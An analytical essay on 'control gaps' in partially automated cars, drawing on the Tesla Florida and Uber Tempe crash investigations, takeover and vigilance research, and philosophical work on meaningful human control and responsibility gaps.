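When brakes fail, the driver is still pursuing the aim and presses the pedal, but the car does not respond to this most proximal of intentions. Mechanics and lawyers have long known how to describe that kind of loss of control. In the Florida crash, by contrast, the brakes would have responded, but the driver never used them. Both problems can occur together, for instance if an inattentive level 2 driver looks up, presses the pedal and finds that the brakes have failed.

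A control gap can exist even on an uneventful trip. If the lorry driver at Williston had waited for Brown to pass, Brown would have driven on towards North Carolina, and no investigator would have looked at his 25 seconds of contact with the wheel. Yet his attention and the car's abilities would have been the same. Tracking depends on what a vehicle would do in different circumstances, so the gap was there whether or not a lorry crossed the road.

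Calvert and colleagues add that an accident does not necessarily mean a loss of control, since a person driving by hand might have crashed too. Crash statistics are therefore an unreliable guide to how common control gaps are, because they leave out gaps that end harmlessly and include crashes with other causes.

A car that detects its driver is asleep and pulls over prevents a crash but doesn't take the driver home. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio would still count this as a response to the driver's wider aim, since they give a gradual stop in the emergency lane as an example of what the Tesla should have done. That seems right, because most drivers would rather arrive late than crash.

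Until the car reacts, however, the sleeping driver depends on the car's ordinary abilities. According to NHTSA, Autopilot at the time sounded chimes 15 and 25 seconds after the first visual warning and began to slow the car after 30 seconds. A car at 74 mph travels about a kilometre in that time. At speeds above 45 mph, the first warning could take one to five minutes to appear.

Where the car stops also matters. In a separate statement, NTSB board member Christopher Hart objected to systems that stop in a travel lane, because doing so on a fast road greatly increases the likelihood of a serious collision. Such a system might avoid one crash but cause another, so it would only partly close the gap.

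In 2016, Autopilot held the car to 45 mph where it could not detect the speed limit. Drivers could go faster by pressing the accelerator, and the car slowed again when they released it. A driver who wants to speed and presses the pedal is acting on that wish by hand, and so has not handed it over to the car. If the driver sits back and lets the car hold 45 mph, neither the driver nor the car acts on the wish, but the car is not missing anything it should have, just as in the case of the driver who wanted to race a friend to the coast.

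A car that carries out its driver's wish may still not serve the driver's wider aim. Brown's car kept to the 74 mph he had chosen, but driving the same stretch at the speed limit would have given him about a second and a half longer to notice the lorry.

### Whether the brake pedal was enough

An obvious objection is that Brown had working brakes and several seconds to use them, so perhaps he had control throughout and failed to exercise it.

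There is a good philosophical case that control can be passive in this way. Carter discusses an example from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, in which a driver lets a car coast downhill. The driver is satisfied with its speed and direction and may never touch the controls. On Frankfurt's account, the driver is still guiding the car, because he "was prepared to intervene if necessary" and was in a position to do so more or less effectively.

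But suppose the coasting driver dozes off. Pressing the brake would still stop the car, but nobody is prepared to press it, and nobody is guiding the car any more. Frankfurt's example therefore does not support the claim that a working pedal is enough. The pedal lets a driver carry out an intention to brake, and a driver who has not seen the lorry does not form that intention. The NTSB found no sign that Brown was aware of the coming crash.

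The objection does show that a control gap is less drastic than a brake failure, because Brown could have ended the gap by looking up, at least until the last few seconds. That may matter a great deal for whether he was to blame, but whether anything was reliably serving his aim is a separate question.

### Supervision as a way of pursuing the aim

The other objection is more fundamental because it challenges the second premise. At level 2, the driver is supposed to keep pursuing safety by supervising, so on this view someone who switches on the system has only changed their method of pursuing it. Tesla's manual called its automatic steering "a hands-on feature", and the company said in 2016 that Autopilot "does not allow the driver to abdicate responsibility", as Fortune reported.

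For an attentive driver this is correct. A woman who watches the traffic with her hands near the wheel is like Frankfurt's coasting driver, and it would be strange to say she has stopped pursuing her aim. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio treat the untouched controls in Florida as a sign that the driver had given up operational control, and argue that he stopped realising his plan by giving it up. But a good supervisor on a quiet road might also leave the pedals alone for a long time.

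The second premise should therefore say that the driver stops realising the aim by giving up operational control *and not supervising well enough to make up for it*. The word "sometimes" in the original definition allows this amendment. Under the amended premise, switching on a level 2 system does not open a control gap by itself.

The amended argument still applies to Brown. The instructions made him a supervisor, but the recorded data and the NTSB's findings suggest that he was not acting as one. As Calvert and colleagues point out, saying that someone should be in control does not mean that they are, or that they can be.

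The control gap differs from ordinary inattentive driving in what the car does while the driver is not paying attention. In a car without automation, a driver who looks away for long will usually drift out of lane, and so has an immediate reason to look back. Autopilot kept Brown's car in its lane at a steady speed, so his inattention had no visible effect until the lorry crossed his path. The NTSB accordingly cited both his inattention and the design that allowed it.

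NHTSA took a more favourable view of the design. It found that Tesla had considered drivers who might stop paying attention, fall asleep or become incapacitated, and that the company's measures appeared to address any unreasonable risk from such misuse. It closed its investigation without identifying a defect, but noted that this did not rule one out. That conclusion is compatible with a control gap, because the test for a defect is whether the risk is unreasonable, and a car can pass it without reliably protecting a driver who has stopped watching the road.

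Calvert and colleagues differ from Mecacci and Santoni de Sio on what counts as supervising "well enough". For Calvert and colleagues, a gap exists when the vehicle cannot handle a situation and needs the driver to intervene, but the driver lacks the capacity to do so. For example, a driver may watch the road conscientiously and still be unable to react in time when the car steers towards a barrier. By Mecacci and Santoni de Sio's wording, there is no gap, because she has not stopped pursuing her aim. By Calvert and colleagues' account there is one, because neither she nor the car can deal with the barrier.

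The second answer is more useful, since partial automation that careful drivers fail to supervise is at least as worrying as the kind that careless drivers misuse. It also makes the argument depend on whether most drivers can supervise well for a whole trip. If they can, control gaps are occasional lapses like Brown's, but if they cannot, a gap is likely to open on many ordinary journeys, even when the driver is trying to follow the instructions.

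## Whether drivers can close the gap by supervising

Calvert and colleagues doubt that ordinary drivers can supervise well enough. They argue that a driver who has only been watching for a long time lacks the capacity to step in properly, and that assigning them the task does not give them that capacity.

### Capacity and the tracing condition

Calvert and colleagues develop this argument from three crashes. Two involved Teslas on Autopilot, one of them the 2016 Florida crash, and the third involved an Uber test vehicle in Arizona. They argue that there is no gap when the automation hands over if one looks only at operational control. The car can keep control or give it back, whether or not the driver is ready. The gap appears only when one considers what the driver and the makers are able to do, which Calvert and colleagues examine using the tracing condition.

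Tracing requires someone who both understands the system and accepts moral responsibility for it. For Calvert and colleagues, understanding includes factual knowledge of the system ("know-that") and the practical ability to use it correctly ("know-how"). A driver who knows from the manual that the car can miss a crossing lorry may still be unable to spot one in time after forty minutes of watching the car steer itself, and on this reading would fail the tracing condition.

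Calvert and colleagues then look for someone who meets both halves of the condition. Drivers should realise that others may hold them responsible, but they lack the know-how. Manufacturers know the system's limits, since they publish them, but many use their disclaimers to avoid legal and moral consequences. Calvert and colleagues suggest that vehicle approval authorities might also be candidates, especially in Europe, but do not pursue the idea. They find nobody who meets both halves, so tracing fails and the vehicle is not under meaningful human control.

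Tracking matters less to the argument, and Calvert and colleagues are inconsistent about it. They first say that all three vehicles failed to respond to the human reasons for braking. Later they allow that the systems might "in some sense" have satisfied tracking for the driver, but their summary table says "no". The scale of proximal and distal reasons may explain why both answers seem plausible. The Teslas would have responded to a foot on the brake, but they did not respond to the driver's plan to arrive safely. The conclusion holds either way, because a failure of tracing is enough to support it.

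A more serious weakness is that Calvert and colleagues infer that the drivers' capacity to monitor "was not sufficient" because none of them took suitable evasive action. People sometimes fail to brake when they could have, and Calvert and colleagues list the state of both Tesla drivers as unknown. Their case therefore depends less on the crashes than on psychological research about monitoring. The Uber crash best shows the difference between what a driver did and what the driver could have done, because investigators could reconstruct what both the vehicle and its operator were doing.

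### The Uber crash in Tempe, Arizona

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo XC90 that Uber had fitted with an experimental driving system hit and killed a 49-year-old woman. She was pushing a bicycle across a street in Tempe, away from any crosswalk. The fullest account is the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

Unlike the level 2 cars on sale, the Volvo had a system that Uber had designed to do all the driving on mapped routes and was still testing. But the woman in the driver's seat had much the same job as a level 2 driver, which was to watch the road and the system and take over in an emergency.

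| Time before impact | System | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 s | Driving at about 44 mph (71 km/h) | Looks down |
| 5.6 s | Detects the pedestrian and classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 s | Switches between "vehicle" and "other", and predicts no conflict | Looking down |
| 2.6 s | Classifies her as a bicycle, still outside the car's path | Looking down |
| 1.5 s | Detects an unknown object partly in the lane and plans to steer around it | Looking down |
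| 1.2 s | Recognises an emergency but withholds braking for one second | Looks up at about 1 s |
| 0.2 s | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 s | Switches off as the operator takes the wheel | Begins to steer left |
| 0.7 s after impact | Off | Brakes |

Calvert and colleagues relied on the preliminary report and wrote that the operator braked just before the collision. According to the final report, she only began to steer before the collision, and the car was still travelling at 39 mph.

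The system failed to predict the pedestrian's path because it discarded her earlier positions each time it reclassified her. It also didn't account for people crossing away from a crosswalk. When it finally detected an emergency, it withheld braking for one second because Uber was worried about false alarms, and it did not alert the operator during that second. After that, it would brake hard only if doing so could prevent the collision entirely, which was no longer possible.

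Uber had also disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking while Uber's system was on, to stop the two from interfering. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the pedestrian's movements. Volvo's emergency braking avoided the collision in 17 and reduced the impact speed to less than 10 mph in the other three.

Uber relied on the operator to handle such emergencies, and the NTSB examined whether she could have handled this one. The car left a bend 3.9 seconds before the impact, about 243 feet (74 metres) from the pedestrian. A driver scanning the straight road would have had the pedestrian in view and could have stopped in time by braking fully within the next 1.9 seconds. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had enough time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity.

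But a television programme was streaming on the operator's phone throughout the trip. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34% of the time looking towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put the phone. Her longest look lasted 26.5 seconds. In roughly the last three minutes she looked down 23 times.

These findings count against a simple claim that the Uber operator lacked the capacity to intervene. She had completed at least three weeks of training, including closed-course practice with motorised dummies as pedestrians, and had travelled the route 73 times with the system on. Uber's rules forbade using a phone at the wheel. The NTSB determined that the probable cause was her distraction by her phone.

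But it also called prolonged distraction of this kind "a typical effect of automation complacency", which roughly means that people stop checking a system that usually works. It listed Uber's failure to guard against this as a contributing factor. Uber's test vehicles had driven the route about 50,000 times. In autumn 2017 the company had stopped putting a second person in each car, which left one operator to watch the road and log events. Although Uber rarely reviewed the video of its operators, it caught 18 of them breaking the phone rule between April 2017 and February 2018. An ordinary level 2 driver usually has no such training and no employer who might check the video.

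"Capacity" can therefore mean either the ability to brake for a pedestrian one is looking at, which this operator almost certainly had, or the ability to keep watching the road for as long as the automation drives well. Calvert and colleagues' argument depends on the second meaning.

### Keeping watch when little happens

Psychologists have studied the decline of *vigilance*, the ability to keep watching for rare events, for decades. Drawing on work by Mackworth from 1964 and later research, Calvert and colleagues write that a driver who only monitors has little to do, and so takes in less of what is happening on the road and what it may lead to. The low demand also temporarily reduces the driver's capability, which makes monitoring worse and reactions slower. In an emergency the driver may even respond incoherently. Calvert and colleagues stress that this is "not purely by choice".

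Psychologists call this lack of demand mental underload. In 2002, Young and Stanton proposed malleable attentional resources theory to explain its effects, arguing that people's capacity for attention shrinks when a task demands little of it. If they are right, a bored driver would have less attention available when the lorry appears, and trying harder might not restore it at once.

Supervision also deprives drivers of practice. Lisanne Bainbridge described this in 1983 as one of the "ironies of automation", because the people who must take over when an automated system fails lose the skills they need to do so. Heikoop and Hagenzieker apply the idea to driving. An action that a driver used to perform without thinking, such as a quick correction in a bend, may require conscious thought after long disuse. They say it is misplaced to expect drivers to take over as if they had been driving by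 hand all along. This is a reasonable inference, but they did not test it on drivers.

The general research makes it likely that drivers' attention declines, but doesn't establish by how much in a modern car. Calvert and colleagues give no figures. The video from Tempe records where one operator looked during a real trip, but a single operator with a phone is a poor guide to the average driver.

Studies of silent failures are more relevant, because nothing prompts the driver to look up. *From Awareness to Intent* (2026) summarises several of them. In one, drivers occupied with another task responded more slowly when lane keeping failed, and strayed out of their lane more often. In another, drivers braked later and took over less well after a silent failure than people who were driving manually. The comparison with manual drivers is more useful for judging how reliably a supervised car achieves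 the driver's aim of arriving safely.

### From the first reaction to a safe takeover

Many experiments measure how long drivers take to resume control after the car signals them to. Eriksson and Stanton reported in 2017 that takeovers in non-critical situations took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds. At 120 km/h, a car travels about 63 metres in the shorter time and 857 metres in the longer.

The automation is still driving for those 857 metres, so a slow handover before a motorway exit may do no harm. Drivers may also respond faster in danger than when they have no reason to hurry. But in a silent failure there is no takeover request, so the driver has to notice the danger before taking over.

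A driver who takes over quickly may also do so before understanding the traffic, and steer into something else. The NTSB describes an earlier incident in which an Uber operator took control to avoid an oncoming vehicle that had entered the lane, but steered into a parked car.

Wang and Zhou (2026) collected the largest recent set of takeovers on real roads for *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*. It contains 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers in 99 vehicle models. The recordings came from cars fitted with openpilot, a driver-assistance system that can either control a car or record what its factory system does. Each recording covers the ten seconds before and after the automation switched off. Factory systems were driving in about two-thirds of the recordings.

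Wang and Zhou excluded takeovers in which the driver was about to turn, change lanes or stop at a traffic light, and analyzed the remaining 6,206. Drivers braked or steered in most of these. In 65.6% of the takeovers where they did, they began while the automation was still on, though usually only a fraction of a second before it switched off.

The researchers measured danger by *time to collision*, the distance to the vehicle ahead divided by the speed at which the car is closing on it. In 2,031 takeovers, the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the automation switched off. In 78.5% of these, the time to collision fell lower in the five seconds after the switch-off than in the five before. When drivers braked, the average time to collision reached its lowest point about 1.2 seconds after the automation switched off.

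This does not necessarily mean that they drove badly. Suppose a car is 40 metres behind another and closing at 10 metres per second. The time to collision is four seconds, and it falls by a second every second if neither driver changes speed. Wang and Zhou show that it starts to rise only once the following car's deceleration exceeds the lead car's by at least the square of the closing speed divided by the gap. Here, that is 100 divided by 40, or 2.5 metres per second squared. Braking that hard takes a moment to build up, so the situation can keep getting worse after the driver has reacted correctly.

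Most of these drivers recovered the situation. Wang and Zhou estimate that half of the closing conflicts were over within about 2.1 seconds and about three-quarters within five. They counted a conflict as over when the time to collision had returned to its earlier level, or the car had stopped closing, for at least a second. Drivers also braked harder when they were closing faster.

Wang and Zhou found some evidence about what made drivers intervene. They built a model of human braking from what drivers did after taking over, then applied it to the seconds before. Takeovers were more likely when the car was closing on the vehicle ahead faster than the model predicted for a human driver. This effect added little to the accuracy of their predictions of takeovers, but it suggests that many of these drivers were watching and noticed that the car was not slowing as they would have.

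The evidence is less reassuring for the most dangerous cases. Wang and Zhou reviewed 749 safety-critical takeovers, and in 323 of them the car was rapidly approaching a vehicle in its path. In 40% of those 323, the time to collision fell below two seconds after the takeover. In about 30%, the video showed a vehicle ahead that was missing from the recorded signals, appeared in them late or was represented inconsistently. Wang and Zhou could not identify which component was responsible or establish whether the factory system had made the same error. If it had, the driver would have faced something close to a silent failure.

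All of these figures describe takeovers that happened, so they exclude drivers who never looked up but whose cars handled the situation anyway. They therefore cannot be used to estimate how often drivers miss something they should have seen. People who fit their cars with openpilot and share the recordings may also be more attentive than most drivers. Researchers can include drivers who fail to respond by staging the same failure for every driver in a simulator, as George and colleagues did in 2026.

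### How Tesla drivers describe their supervision

It is hard to tell from records of pedals and distances why some drivers relax. Suryana, Nordhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Meaningful human control of partially automated driving systems*, looked for reasons in interviews with people who used both Autopilot and the test version of Full Self-Driving. They analysed 99 of the 103 interviews, leaving out four in German. Suryana and others had used the same 99 interviews for their 2024 study of drivers' expectations, but the 2025 study examined both tracking and tracing.

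To assess tracking, they checked whether four safety features worked as Tesla described them and whether drivers found them safe and trustworthy. More than 80% of the remarks about lane keeping, and more than 80% of those about blind-spot monitoring, met both criteria. Drivers praised lane keeping especially on long motorway trips.

Drivers' experiences with emergency braking and collision warnings were much more mixed. One driver's car braked for a suddenly stopped vehicle that the driver had not seen. Others described cars that braked for nothing or did not respond to debris on a highway. Drivers also complained about features that worked as Tesla intended, such as warnings about vehicles that were still far away. The cars met expectations more consistently in routine driving than in sudden, unexpected situations, where a supervising driver matters most.

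To assess tracing, Suryana and colleagues looked at whether drivers knew they should stay alert with both hands on the wheel, were ready to correct the car, and accepted responsibility for it. All 19 drivers counted on this last point accepted responsibility. One driver expected to lose in court if they blamed Autopilot for a crash.

Their habits varied much more. Thirty-nine drivers mentioned keeping both hands on the wheel and 13 mentioned one, sometimes with just enough weight to register on the car's sensor. Another 16 said their grip depended on which system they were using. The system also affected alertness for 26 drivers and readiness to intervene for 28.

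The drivers tended to be more watchful with Full Self-Driving than with Autopilot. They trusted Full Self-Driving less and often used it in towns, while they used Autopilot on motorways. One driver was "hyper aware" with Full Self-Driving but "not so much" prepared with Autopilot. Another felt less prepared with Autopilot because "I trust it more". Suryana and colleagues conclude that drivers become less ready to correct a system as they grow more confident in it.

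If that is right, a car that fails less often could leave its driver less protected. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a car needs the driver to take over once every 100 kilometres, and a wary driver misses one in a hundred of these failures, or one every 10,000 kilometres. The maker then improves the car so that it fails only once every 1,000 kilometres, but the driver relaxes and misses one failure in five, or one every 5,000 kilometres. In practice, the improvement might easily outweigh the loss of attention, and the interviews don't show which effect is larger. But while the driver remains the backup, makers cannot assume that better automation narrows the control gap.

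The interviews support half of Calvert and colleagues' analysis of the driver quite well. Drivers accept that they are responsible, but this does not reliably keep them ready to act. Drivers' own accounts are weaker evidence on whether they are *unable* to stay ready.

Self-reports have other problems. Suryana and colleagues recruited mainly through online Tesla groups, and Tesla had selected the Full Self-Driving users partly by their safety scores. Some participants may have given the answers they thought they should. In Tempe, the Uber operator told investigators that she had been using the system's tablet just before the crash, but its data contradicted her. However, people who want to look responsible would exaggerate how attentive they are, so their admissions of inattention are probably the more trustworthy part of the interviews.

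### Crash rates, successful interventions and experience

A lower crash rate under supervised automation than in manual driving might be more direct evidence that drivers supervise well enough, but Calvert and colleagues consider it inconclusive whether automated vehicles are safer than conventional ones. They cite an estimate of one accident per 42,017 miles for automated vehicles, with most accidents happening at under 10 mph and causing little or no damage. However, these vehicles have covered too few miles, and in unrepresentative conditions, to settle the comparison.

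Crash counts also include many events that reveal little about supervision. Uber's test vehicles had 37 crashes and other incidents in automated mode between September 2016 and the Tempe crash. In 33 of them, another vehicle hit the test vehicle, most often from behind.

The evidence is firmer for emergency braking and forward-collision warnings. According to Suryana and colleagues, a 2017 study by Cicchino found that these features significantly reduce the rate at which cars hit the vehicle in front. But they can assist someone who is driving by hand, so the result does not apply to systems that steer while the driver watches. A fair comparison for level 2 would need similar drivers on the same roads in similar weather. Even then, a low crash rate could mean either that drivers supervised well or that they seldom had to intervene.

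Successful interventions are better evidence that attentive drivers can often deal with the car's mistakes. One of the Tesla users took over when the car was about to run over a piece of wood at highway speed. Another, in Suryana and colleagues' 2024 study, kept a foot on the accelerator almost all the time to override sudden braking. Wang and Zhou recorded thousands of takeovers, and most of the conflicts they followed ended within seconds.

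Some Tesla users even said that automation made them more attentive. They said that because they no longer had to keep the car in its lane, they looked further ahead, checked their mirrors more often and felt less tired. This is plausible, and it means that doing less work at the wheel need not make drivers less aware of the road. Drivers evidently differ in whether they use the spare attention to supervise or to look at the scenery.

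Calvert and colleagues therefore overstate their case when they say that drivers lack the capacity to intervene. A more defensible claim is that nobody can rely on drivers to keep watching when the automation has worked well for a long time. This weaker claim is still enough to establish a control gap, because the amended second premise requires only that the driver is not supervising well enough to compensate for handing over operational control. If the claim is right, gaps are also likely to be more than rare lapses, although no one has established how often they occur.

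Experience helps drivers supervise in some ways, but it can also make them less attentive. One Tesla driver kept both feet ready for the pedals in places where the car seemed less trustworthy. Another had learned not to take both hands off the wheel when using Full Self-Driving. But a third had "gotten comfortable with it over time" and no longer paid full attention on familiar roads. Drivers can learn to expect a mistake that the car makes at the same junction every week, but they have much less chance to learn to expect a lorry that breaks down on a stretch of motorway where the car has never failed. After a hundred uneventful trips, they may also be less likely to watch for one.

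## How a control gap differs from a responsibility gap

Suppose that on a driver's hundredth trip, her car fails to detect a broken-down lorry and hits it while she is not watching. If, in the minutes before the crash, nothing was reliably serving her aim of arriving safely, there was a control gap. Who deserves the blame is a separate question. There is a responsibility gap if nobody deserves it, although it seems that somebody should. People easily confuse the two gaps because blame usually depends on control.

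### Matthias's problem

Andreas Matthias introduced the idea of a responsibility gap in *The responsibility gap* (2004). He begins with the usual way of assigning responsibility for machines. If a machine works as its maker specified, the operator is responsible for what it does, and accepts this responsibility by switching it on. If it departs from the specification, the maker is responsible. For example, someone who burns down a house while using an ordinary candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, its maker is responsible because users don't expect that.

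Matthias thinks this practice is fair because responsibility goes to whoever has control. An operating manual describes what the machine will do, so the operator can predict and direct it. An operator with less control bears less responsibility. For example, if a technician on Earth steers a Mars rover through a sandstorm with a 20-minute signal delay, and the rover falls into a hole, nobody is at fault and society absorbs the loss.

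Machines that learn while in use are harder to fit into this practice. Suppose the rover teaches itself which terrain is easy to cross and then drives into a hole. The operator didn't command it to go there, and the programmer wrote a sound algorithm but could not know what the rover would learn on Mars. Some machines also learn by trial and error, so they have to make mistakes. Matthias concluded that for a growing class of machine actions "nobody has enough control" to take on the responsibility, and he called this the responsibility gap. Society must either give up such machines, which he considers unrealistic, or find a way to deal with the gap.

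Da Silva (2024), in *Responsibility Gaps*, describes a responsibility gap as a mismatch between how much responsibility people firmly feel someone should bear and how much the leading theories can assign to anyone. An accident for which nobody is to blame is therefore not always a responsibility gap. If a storm destroys a house despite every reasonable precaution, there is no mismatch, since it would be unreasonable to expect anyone to be responsible. Da Silva also discusses a test from the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich, under which there is a gap if nobody is responsible but a human being who had done the same thing would be. There is a gap if nobody is responsible when an automated car hits a cyclist whom any careful driver would have avoided, but not if a tree falls directly in front of the car.

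Some philosophers deny that responsibility gaps exist at all. Those who accept them do not all think that learning machines are the only source.

### Four kinds of responsibility gap

In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) argue that large organisations created responsibility gaps before machines could learn, because so many people contribute to what an organisation does. They also point out that "responsibility" has several meanings, and distinguish four kinds of gap.

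A *culpability gap* exists when nobody can legitimately be blamed for a wrong. One example is a car whose driver relies on an automated system from one company, with digital systems from another and a learning component from a third. The system also uses data from other drivers, while public agencies set the standards and license the drivers. After an avoidable crash, each of these people and organisations may have a good excuse, because none of them could have predicted or prevented it alone.

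A *moral accountability gap* exists when people cannot explain their own conduct to others. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci describe a doctor who cannot tell a patient how an AI system reached a diagnosis. A driver whose car braked hard when the road ahead was clear might be unable to tell an injured person in the car behind why it braked.

A *public accountability gap* concerns officials, who have a duty to explain their decisions to the public. A road authority might approve an automated car on the advice of the maker's engineers and then be unable to tell residents why it considered the software safe.

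An *active responsibility gap* arises before anything has gone wrong. People have a duty to prevent harm, but they are unaware of it, or lack the ability or motivation to fulfil it. For example, a product manager at a carmaker may believe that inattentive drivers are not her concern. A driver may know that he has to supervise but be unable to keep supervising for an hour.

The active responsibility gap is the closest of the four to a control gap, and the inattentive driver may be an example of both. But the two differ, because the control gap would close if the maker made the car able to handle the whole trip by itself, even if the driver remained just as bad at supervising.

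Da Silva doubts that grouping all four together helps, because a solution to one may not help with another. For example, an engineer may be able to explain exactly why the car braked, which would help with accountability, but there may still be nobody to blame. This is a good reason to compare the control gap with the culpability gap in particular, the kind Matthias had in mind.

### Four differences between the gaps

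| | Control gap | Responsibility gap |
|---|---|---|
| What is missing | Reliable pursuit of the driver's aim | Anyone who properly bears responsibility for the harm |
| Must harm have occurred? | No | Yes |
| Whom one asks about | The driver and the vehicle, during the trip | Everyone who contributed to the harm, including makers, suppliers and regulators |
| What would close it | A driver who supervises well, or a vehicle that reliably copes without one | Someone with enough knowledge and control to answer for the harm |

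Mecacci and Santoni de Sio wrote that the Tesla in the 2016 Florida crash was designed to leave room for responsibility gaps as well as control gaps. A design can therefore make a responsibility gap likely before anyone is hurt. But there is nothing to blame anyone for until harm occurs, whereas a control gap can begin and end on a trip without incident.

The gaps also have different remedies. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that a car company manager can be to blame for putting a vehicle on public roads while knowing that nobody could sufficiently predict its behaviour, as can the head of a road safety agency who allows it. If either decides this with full knowledge, somebody is responsible for any resulting crash, but the vehicle is no more predictable.

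Compensation does not necessarily close either gap. Da Silva points out that the law can require people to pay for a harm they are not morally responsible for. The victim may badly need the money even if nobody deserves the blame.

### Cases in which the gaps coincide or come apart

Both gaps can be present in one crash. For example, a driver who has supervised a level 2 car for an hour might start thinking about dinner without noticing that her mind has drifted. The car's attention-monitoring camera wrongly registers her as watching the road. The software then fails to recognise a lorry with an unusual reflective tank, and the car hits it. There was a control gap because neither the driver nor the car was reliably carrying out her intentions. A person who drove into the lorry by hand in clear daylight would normally be to blame. But if the maker had tested the camera and the software as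 thoroughly as anyone knew how, and had good reason to trust both, then the driver and the maker each have a reasonable excuse, so there is also a responsibility gap.

The example depends on generous assumptions about the maker. If the company knew that drivers' minds often wander and that its camera often misses this, it would have little excuse. Real crashes are seldom so clear. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio suggest that the driver in Florida may not have been fully responsible, because he may have lacked training, misjudged his own limits or been misled by the name "Autopilot". But the lorry driver had failed to yield, and Tesla knew of limits that it described in its manual. The crash is therefore a good example of a control gap, but it may not be an example of a responsibility gap.

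A control gap can also exist when it is clear who will answer for a crash. On 28 May 2026, the Chinese carmaker BYD promised to cover losses from crashes involving the city-driving function of its God's Eye driver assistance system. According to *比亚迪率先承诺为城市领航安全兜底 开创全民城市领航时代* (2026) from 财经网, a Chinese business news site, BYD will pay for repairs, damage to other people's property and injuries for one year when its car is at fault, with no charge to the owner and no upper limit. BYD says that every model with God's Eye exceeds the minimum requirements of China's coming level 2 standard (Monika, 2026, *BYD gains safety-management certification ahead of China's mandatory L2 standard*).

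BYD's promise applies only if the driver was using the function in compliance with the rules. If that includes supervising, the promise may exclude the inattentive driver, who is the one in a control gap. But another maker could accept all liability for its level 2 system, whatever the driver was doing. If that maker also knew exactly which hazards the system could miss and sold it anyway, it would pay and people could fairly blame it. The control gap would remain, because the car would still fail to detect the lorry and the driver would still be looking elsewhere. Less than two weeks after BYD's announcement, Tessier (2026), in *BYD et les limites de l'Œil de Dieu*, wrote that defects in God's Eye raised questions about its reliability, which a promise to pay cannot settle.

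A responsibility gap can occur without a control gap if the vehicle is reliable. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci suggest that a self-driving car in a dedicated lane, with signs it can read and fairly predictable traffic, could be under meaningful human control without supervision. Suppose a level 4 shuttle in such a lane has for many years carried passengers more safely than a careful human driver would. One morning its learning software mistakes a kneeling repair worker for an empty stretch of lane, and the shuttle injures him. A human driver would be to blame for this, but the makers and the operator had taken every reasonable precaution. The passengers had left the driving to a vehicle that reliably served their aim. One mistake doesn't make the shuttle unreliable, since careful human drivers also make mistakes.

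Finally, a crash can involve neither gap. Suppose a driver watching the road in a level 2 car sees the broken-down lorry and notices that the car has begun to brake. She presses the accelerator to squeeze past and hits the lorry. She was still controlling the car and trying to reach her destination, though recklessly, and she is plainly to blame.

### How each gap can lead to the other

Although the gaps are distinct, a control gap makes a responsibility gap more likely. Most accounts of blame require that a person knew the relevant facts and had some control over what happened. A driver who has stopped watching does not know about the lorry, and if the automation largely caused her inattention, she has at least a partial excuse.

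Santoni de Sio and Mecacci describe how there can then be no one to blame for a crash. The managers and designers may have the technical ability to prevent crashes but lack the motivation, while the drivers have the motivation but lack the skills. If no individual meets all the conditions for blame, an avoidable crash may go unpunished. The opposite danger is scapegoating, in which people blame someone who had no fair chance to avoid the wrong.

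They use the 2018 Uber crash in Tempe, Arizona, to argue for looking beyond the driver when assigning responsibility. In their view, the legal case against the operator relied on a narrow notion of control, which made her responsible because she could have intervened. They think Uber also deserves some blame, at least provisionally, because it chose to test features on public roads before they were safe. They say the same of the Arizona authorities, who allowed the tests to attract technology companies. The argument is stronger against Uber, which had disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking and taken the second person out of the car. If they are right, the control gap in this crash left several parties to blame. The result of a control gap therefore depends on what people knew and decided beforehand, as well as on the driver's state at the moment of the crash.

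Responsibility gaps can in turn help control gaps persist. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that people who can regularly avoid blame have less incentive to improve safety or pay attention. If carmakers never have to answer for inattentive drivers, they have less reason to build cars that keep drivers attentive or can cope with inattention. Scapegoating drivers has a similar effect on carmakers, because the drivers take all the blame.

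Making someone responsible can also weaken control. According to 财经网, use of BYD's automated parking rose from 21% to 93% after the company promised in July 2025 to cover parking accidents. The figures don't show that the promise caused the increase or that drivers became less careful, and 财经网 reports that the accident rate was almost zero. But if a similar promise made drivers watch less closely in city traffic, it would reduce a responsibility gap while widening a control gap.

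### Beckers and colleagues' experiment

In *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2022) tested whether people blame a driver less when they think she was less able to avoid the crash. They recruited 250 people with driving licences through an online platform and excluded 12 who failed attention checks. The remaining 238 had a median age of 25.

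Each participant read one of five short stories about a driver called Robyn. In every story, the partially automated car had driven successfully for a long time. It then met a situation it did not know and asked Robyn to take over immediately. She failed to do so, and the car crashed. The stories differed in what Robyn had been doing:

- She was paying full attention.
- She was looking for a podcast on the car's screen for a few seconds.
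- Her mind had briefly wandered to what she would have for dinner.
- She had been reading news articles on the screen for a few minutes.
- She was daydreaming about her holiday plans.

Participants rated from 0 to 100 how aware Robyn was of the situation and how able she was to take control successfully. They then rated how responsible Robyn, the car and the manufacturer were for the accident, and explained their answers.

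Participants understood that distraction mattered. The published coefficients correspond to average awareness ratings of about 81 when the driver, Robyn, was attentive, 38 after a short distraction and 31 after a long one. Ratings of her ability to take control were about 35 points lower when she was distracted.

But the participants still held Robyn mainly responsible. In the statistical model, the car's responsibility rating was 65.4 points lower than hers, and the manufacturer's was 55.6 points lower. Participants who thought she was less able to intervene did not blame her significantly less, nor did they shift blame to the car or the manufacturer. The coefficient linking ability to responsibility was 0.07, with a 99% confidence interval from −0.07 to 0.23. Even at the top of that interval, a 35-point drop in ability would lower her responsibility rating by only about eight points.

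Distraction slightly increased the blame (estimate 10.2, 99% interval 0.33 to 21.5). It made no significant difference whether Robyn had chosen to look at the screen or her mind had wandered. This is surprising, because people usually judge a deliberate choice more harshly than an unintended lapse.

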